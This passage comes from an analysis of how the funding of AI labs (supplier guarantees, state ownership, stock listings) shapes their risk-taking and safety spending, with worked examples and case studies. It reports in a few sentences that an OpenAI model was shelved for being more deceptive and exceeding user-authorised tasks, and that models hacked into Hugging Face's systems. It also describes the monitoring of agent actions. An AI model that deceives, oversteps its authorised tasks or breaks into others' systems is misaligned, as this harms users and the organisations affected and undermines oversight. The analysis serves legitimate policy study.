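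The second row assumes that the state cares only about money. A state that valued the national prestige or military strength from a success at more than $30 billion would choose the gamble too. A state might also avoid profitable risks to protect jobs. The studies of privatised firms are consistent with a state that wants stability, and the 2019 study of banks is consistent with one that wants loans to go to political favourites.

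Owners don't necessarily supervise closely either. Germany's savings banks had public owners throughout, and Gropp and colleagues still found that the banks made riskier loans while the guarantee lasted. The politicians involved did not pay for losses themselves, and creditors with a guarantee had little reason to scrutinize the banks. A controlling state is likely to reduce risk only if it wants less risk and monitors the firm.

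The labs' backers mostly have limited control. Broadcom and Nvidia can take over leases if a lab defaults, but they can't choose its projects before then. The US government has no shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Liang Wenfeng can easily outvote Beijing's fund. Among the companies covered here, only Humain clearly has a state owner with full control, and it mainly builds data centres.

### How far the results carry to AI labs

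Banks are a poor match for labs in one important way, because banks fund most of their assets with debt, while labs have raised most of their own money by selling shares. If the company in the example had $80 billion of shareholders' money and only $20 billion of debt, its shareholders would bear the whole $60 billion loss, so the guarantee would give them no reason to gamble. OpenAI, which had no debt in March 2026, looks much more like this company than like a bank.

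Anthropic's purchase commitments weaken that argument. They equalled about 53% of its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, so the commitments would exceed the valuation if it fell by half. The separate companies that buy Anthropic's chips have an even thinner equity cushion, which was only about 2% of the funding in the Big Sky deal. Anthropic decides how many chips they buy, and senior lenders have less reason to question the number when Broadcom will cover their losses. The bank evidence therefore seems most relevant to how much computing power labs commit to buy.

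Private guarantors are also less generous than states. Broadcom, for example, earns money from the chips it helps finance and caps its liability. It also leaves junior lenders exposed to losses, which gives them a strong reason to check Anthropic's plans. Such guarantees should therefore affect risk less than a free, unlimited one would.

Fast growth makes the predictions less certain. OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth more than a trillion dollars to their shareholders, and this charter value is a reason to avoid bankruptcy. But much of it depends on staying near the frontier. A lab that expects to fall behind if it slows down may consider a huge chip order the safer choice. A lab that has already fallen behind has less to protect and more reason to gamble, as the savings banks did in the study that found more risk after the reform. A backer who withdrew from a failing lab could therefore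 make it more reckless.

Unlike banks, labs also have no financial regulator that can order them to hold more capital or replace managers who take on too many commitments. Dam and Koetter measured moral hazard among supervised banks, so their estimate could be too low for a lab that expects rescue to a similar degree. Lenders can set their own conditions, but the American bailout suggests that companies will take risks those conditions don't measure. For example, SpaceX could keep its promised $25 billion in cash and still commit to far more data centres than it can use.

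The evidence is weakest on harm to people outside the company, because these studies measured spreads, defaults, loan quality and financial volatility. A lab could be financially sound and still release a model that helped someone carry out a devastating cyberattack, and these measures would not capture that harm.

Having plenty of equity doesn't solve this problem. If a lab worth $1.25 trillion caused $3 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most $1.25 trillion, and the public would bear the remaining $1.75 trillion even if courts held the company fully responsible. Limited liability therefore acts like a free guarantee from the public. Lenders would charge for the danger only as far as they expected it to stop the lab from repaying them, and they would have less reason to charge for it if a supplier guaranteed the debt.

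A controlling state might care more about the harm, since the victims could be its own citizens. But the evidence that state-owned firms avoid risk comes mostly from ordinary companies whose governments had reasons to want steady jobs and services. A government that sees AI as a race with a rival could want its lab to move faster, and its control would then increase the danger.

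## Whether funding conditions change what labs spend on safety

Suppose a lab can spend $100 million on a system that catches dangerous uses of its models. It expects the system to prevent $17 million of losses a year for ten years, mostly from lawsuits and lost customers. A dollar saved in ten years is worth less than a dollar today, so the lab discounts the savings at its cost of capital, *r*. If someone else would bear a share *b* of the losses, the lab counts only the rest:

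$$\text{Value to the lab} = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{(1-b) \times 17}{(1+r)^t}$$

| Cost of capital | Share of losses that others bear | Value to the lab | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | None | $125 million | Yes |
| 12.5% | None | $94 million | No |
| 6% | 30% | $88 million | No |

Backing can change both *r* and *b*. Cutting the cost of capital from 12.5% to 6% makes the system worth a third more to the lab. But if the backer also takes on a quarter of the losses, that gain disappears. Beyond a quarter, the lab has less reason to buy the system than it had with no backer at all. (The two rates are close to what xAI paid on its 2025 notes and SpaceX on its first bonds, although those are costs of debt alone.)

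The guarantees suppliers have given so far probably change *b* very little. Broadcom has promised to pay Anthropic's lenders but not people harmed by Claude, so Anthropic would still face their lawsuits. A government that rescued a lab after a disaster would take on far more of the loss.

Expensive capital most discourages safety work whose benefits come late. If the same $170 million of expected losses all fell in the tenth year, preventing them would be worth $95 million today when discounted at 6%, but only $52 million at 12.5%. Research on the dangers of models that don't exist yet probably fits this case better than a misuse filter does.

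The $17 million estimate is the calculation's weak point. Nobody can estimate the yearly cost of a rare catastrophe to within a factor of ten, so a manager who wants to approve or reject the system can usually choose a figure that justifies the decision. Cheap capital also makes a bigger model look like a better investment, and the lab may not have enough chips or engineers for both the model and the system.

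### Evidence from other industries

Economists have found that companies short of money tend to be less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was strongest among the smaller ones. Bad management could cause both financial losses and accidents, so this doesn't prove that a lack of money caused the accidents.

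Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, provided stronger evidence of causation by studying sudden changes in companies' cash flow. Workers' injury rates rose after a company lost cash and fell after it gained some. They were also higher at companies with more debt. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) found that product recalls, too, were more likely at companies that had more debt or were closer to financial distress.

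One explanation is that safety spending can itself bring bankruptcy nearer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can fail from poor profits or from accident costs. The company takes too little care if poor profits are the main threat, but it may take more care than is efficient if accident costs are, because its owners would lose all their future profits as well as their current assets.

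Two invented labs show how this works. Each has a 0.1% chance of a ruinous accident this year and can halve it with extra safety spending:

| | Lab short of cash | Lab with plenty of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of running out of money, before the spending | 10% | 0.5% |
| Chance of running out of money, after it | 10.2% | 0.51% |
| Change in the total chance of failure | +0.15 points | -0.04 points |

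The safety spending prevents the same amount of harm at both labs, but it improves only the rich lab's chance of survival. Trout thinks AI start-ups are mostly in the poorer lab's position, because falling behind competitors threatens them more immediately than a rare disaster does.

A well-funded company can still neglect safety. DuPont was rich and respected when it polluted the area around its West Virginia plant with C8, a chemical used to make Teflon. The damage eventually cost it around a billion dollars. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2017) used internal documents from the trials to rule out ignorance and bad governance as causes. They concluded that polluting made financial sense for DuPont as long as its chance of getting caught was below about 19%.

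In the safety example's terms, DuPont's *b* was very high, because its neighbours bore the harm and the company controlled most of the evidence. A lab that expected to pay for only 19% of the harm it caused would value the $125 million system at about $24 million, and no realistic interest rate would make that a good investment.

Airlines and DuPont differ mainly in who gets hurt. Passengers can avoid an airline that crashes, so a safer airline may earn more, but DuPont's neighbours weren't its customers and couldn't take their business elsewhere. Labs have both kinds of problem. Trout points out that a lab would win business by stopping its models from making things up, but would gain no clear advantage over its competitors by making a very rare catastrophe even rarer. Financial pressure should therefore most harm the safety work that customers don't notice.

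### Errors that customers pay for

Even when customers do care about safety, a lab may not get the full benefit of providing it. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a lab that sells a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The model has four stages:

1. The lab decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each company over a fee.
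3. Each company decides how much safety training to add.
4. The companies compete for customers.

If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the travel agency bears the cost. The lab gains from preventing such errors only because a safer model can command a higher fee. It has to share that gain with the agencies, so it may do too little. For a flat subscription fee, and as long as the companies do some safety training too, Tsoy's formulas imply that

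$$\frac{\text{safety data the lab buys}}{\text{amount that would maximise joint profit}} \approx \phi^{\,1/(1-\rho)}$$

Here *φ* is the lab's bargaining power, from 0 to 1, and *ρ* measures how well its safety training carries over to the companies' own tasks. When both are 0.5, the lab buys about a quarter of the amount that would be best for everyone's profits. If its bargaining power rises to 0.8, it buys about 64% of that amount.

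The companies, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise joint profit, because a safer chatbot takes customers from their rivals. They also make up for any safety investment the lab leaves out, so in this version of the model the lab's underinvestment makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the final product less safe.

Tsoy's model doesn't include a cost of capital. If expensive funding raised the lab's cost of safety training by 10%, the same formulas (with *ρ* at 0.5) imply that the lab would do about 17% less of it, and the companies would again make up the difference. So for everyday errors, a lab's funding may affect who pays for safety more than how much safety there is.

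Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, so that reassurance doesn't extend to them. A travel agency has neither the means nor much reason to stop an AI model from helping someone build a weapon. Tsoy also assumes that more safety data reliably reduces errors and that no company can use AI to drive the others out of business.

### Where safety compute comes from

Once a lab has committed to paying for its chips, using some of them for safety means giving up whatever else it could have done with them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) studies a lab that starts with 50% of its computing power in research on more capable models, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Any increase in safety research has to take chips from one of the other two uses.

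The scenario covers the 18 months between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms the top human experts. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. At any moment the risk is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

*F* is the capability of the best model, and *Ḟ* is how fast it is rising. The *h* term is the risk from such a model existing for another month, and the *k* term is the risk from training a stronger one. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all later risk, so knowledge gained earlier reduces more of the total risk.

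Half of the initial safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the rest grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Tripling that share therefore makes learning much less than three times as fast. In the table, all the extra chips for safety are diverted from serving customers, who lose the same amount of service in each of the last two rows.

| Safety research's share of computing power | Chance of catastrophe |
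|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Over a third at first, falling to 5% by the halfway point in capability | 51.0% |

The 75% starting risk is an assumption from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan started from 25% instead, early safety research cut the risk to about 14%. The useful result is the comparison between the rows, where a lab gets more protection from doing safety research early than from spreading it evenly, even though it has the fewest chips and usually the least revenue early on. Patient funding could make early safety research easier, since a lab that must show sales growth before its next funding round will be tempted to put safety off.

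If the lab halved the share of its chips used for capability research, it would reach the endpoint after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is small because the lab keeps adding chips and research speed depends only on the square root of computing power. Gan finds that research becomes the cheaper source of compute for safety once it uses more than about 64% of the total.

Anthropic seems to be above that 64% line. Gan calculates from the company's stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more includes free users and internal use as well as research, so research's share could still be below 64%. For OpenAI, the estimates Gan cites put research and development at about three-quarters of computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025.

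Gan's lab has no shareholders, lenders or revenue targets, but real labs do, and those could change which work gets fewer chips. Anthropic's notes to Broadcom become more expensive if it misses revenue conditions, which gives it a reason to protect the chips that serve customers. Competition gives it a reason to protect capability research. Neither pressure protects safety research, so managers would have to insist on protecting it.

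The scenario has other gaps. It represents rivals only as a limit on how far the lab can fall behind, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Safety work also sometimes makes models more capable, which would change the results.

### Whether labs could pay for the harm

A company that can't pay for all the damage it might cause, which lawyers call "judgment-proof," has less reason to prevent that damage. Trout examined whether the labs could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but many start-ups plausibly couldn't. It was uncertain whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they would have had to raise the money from investors who might have been trying to pull out.

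Those judgements were based on finances from mid-2025, and Anthropic has since become much richer. A $20 billion bill would take less than a tenth of the cash and credit available to it after November's listing. The listing gave it more to lose from an accident of this size, which should make it more careful. It could still run out of money after a much larger disaster.

Trout doubts that ability to pay matters most. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on the race for market share, on safety research that competitors can copy for free, and on overconfident founders. His guess about Altman and Musk is not based on measurement, but it fits the DuPont case, where the company had the money and polluted anyway.

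Trout's remedy is compulsory insurance against catastrophes, preferably from an insurer that the labs own together. (He works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.) The American nuclear industry has a similar system. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another. An operator must belong to the institute to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspection results affect its premium.

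A lab's funding costs could be tied directly to its safety record. Anthropic's $15 billion credit line gets cheaper if the company's credit rating improves, but a credit rating measures the risk to lenders, and a lab could improve its rating by cutting a safety team to save cash. An insurer that would have to pay victims has a stronger reason to examine how the lab tests its models. But it would have to price a kind of disaster that has never happened, and might get the price badly wrong.

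### What labs disclose about safety spending

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on the resources a frontier lab devotes to safety. About 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*. The share was 12% for research that AI agents carried out themselves. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it classified work that contributed equally to safety and capability as capability work.

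The 6% is a share of research computing, not of Anthropic's budget, so it leaves out salaries. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the range of 6 to 12% as the share of "computing resources" going to "safety monitoring". The first phrase sounds broader than what Anthropic measured, and the second sounds narrower. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share understates the effort.

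Anthropic spent roughly $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, or about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. If the July week was typical and every chip had been doing research, safety would have used about $590 million of that. This is a rough ceiling, and the true amount must be well below it because many of the chips were serving customers.

It is hard to say whether 6% is low. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, but their proposal was about money, and no lab publishes a figure that would allow a proper comparison. One week's measurement also can't show a trend, so outsiders would need the same measurement from before and after the November listing to learn whether it changed anything. Anthropic has said it will publish these measurements regularly, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of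 AI development inside frontier labs* it also promised to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside the company.

Anthropic has disclosed that in August its systems screened more than a billion actions by its AI agents and blocked over 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Other software checks completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to human reviewers, according to IT之家. Anthropic therefore spends something on oversight, but these figures don't include the dangerous actions its systems missed.

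Anthropic's stock-market filing is less helpful. In it, the company says it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep up, but also that it manages its computing as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan notes that the 6% therefore rests on staff's best-effort labels for one week.

Other companies' disclosures are less useful. SpaceX and DeepSeek publish no separate figure for safety. In 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on controlling superhuman AI, over four years. It later disbanded the team responsible. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the amount was fixed, so its share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the total grew. If the total has doubled every year since, 20% in mid-2023 would have fallen to 2.5% by mid-2026.

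September's voluntary agreement among the leading companies won't fill the gap because, as Gan points out, it doesn't specify how much computing power they should devote to safety research.

### Safety grades by type of backing

Without comparable budgets, outsiders can look at how independent reviewers judge the labs. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called for a pause in training the most powerful models in 2023, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. These are the grades from December 2025:

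| Developer | Main backing at the time | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Suppliers and strategic investors | C+ |
| OpenAI | Suppliers and strategic investors | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Rich parent company | C |
| Meta | Rich parent company | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Rich parent company | D- |
| xAI | Musk, private investors and lenders | D |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Private investors and Chinese local governments | D |
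| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that rely on suppliers, have the best grades, but both began with safety as a stated purpose years before they needed hundreds of billions of dollars of chips, so the suppliers should not get the credit. Google and Meta could both borrow very cheaply, yet their grades are a full letter apart, a gap nearly as large as the one between the highest grade in the table and DeepSeek's.

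Eight companies are too few to separate the effect of backing from the effects of country, age and leadership. The index also rewards companies for publishing their policies, so a lab that does careful work in private could score badly. A better test would follow one lab as its funding changes. The December 2025 grades predate SpaceX's purchase of xAI and DeepSeek's outside funding, so they could be the baseline for two such comparisons. A change in xAI's grade might still be due to new rules or a new model rather than SpaceX's money.

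### OpenAI shelves a model

Decisions that cost a lab money are better evidence of its priorities than its published policies. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal, cited by Reuters, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

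OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing and still raising private money, so it had good reason to want a new product. The delay's cost isn't public, but OpenAI expected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026, or an average of $3 billion a month. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, each month of delay cost about $300 million in revenue.

On a favourable reading, OpenAI's safety tests can stop a release even when the company needs revenue and investors are watching. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI had also paused some training, that month or earlier, after its models hacked into the systems of the start-up Hugging Face. OpenAI has since said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

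A sceptic would say that OpenAI could have made this choice without caring about safety. Businesses won't pay much for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and a scandal just before a listing could cost OpenAI far more than $300 million. A 1% fall from its November valuation would be $12.5 billion. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up only a month or two of sales.

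Both readings can be true. Even if the sceptical one is right, investors' interests were aligned with users', because the accident that would have harmed users could also have cost investors money. This alignment is most reliable for faults that customers would notice quickly. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were of that kind, so the episode is weak evidence about what OpenAI would do with a model that pleased customers but was dangerous to everyone else.

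### Anthropic delays a training run

Anthropic's decision is closer to that harder case. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

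About $8 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in an average six weeks of the coming year, whether or not it is training a model. A six-week pause in training would cost much less than that, because Anthropic can sell some of the chips' time to customers, who have generally wanted more computing power than it could supply. The risk that a competitor gets ahead matters more than the lost money.

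On the favourable reading, the listing made this caution financially possible. Anthropic no longer had to impress anyone with a new model to pay its bills, and its founders and trust hold enough votes to ignore shareholders who objected. The lab with plenty of cash in the earlier example behaves the same way. Anthropic also acted before any failed test or accident forced it to.

A sceptic could point out that Anthropic announced the delay only after it had the investors' money, when the announcement could no longer hurt the sale. Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research, and it gained a reputation for restraint while lawmakers were considering how to regulate the industry. The delay was also only six weeks, so Anthropic could make up much of the lost time.

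The AI Futures Project supports part of this criticism. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), its forecasters estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. An effect much shorter than the six-week delay is plausible because smaller experiments continue during that time and other labs haven't stopped.

In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the starting 5% share adds 0.086 to *S*. The extra learning from a six-week delay in dangerous capabilities would cut the remaining risk by about 11%, compared with about 0.7% for a delay of two and a half days. Gan assumed that rate of learning, so these figures are rough illustrations, not forecasts. Anthropic could cut the risk by more than 0.7% if it moved more of its researchers and chips into safety during the shorter delay, but outsiders wouldn't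 know whether it had unless it published another measurement like July's.
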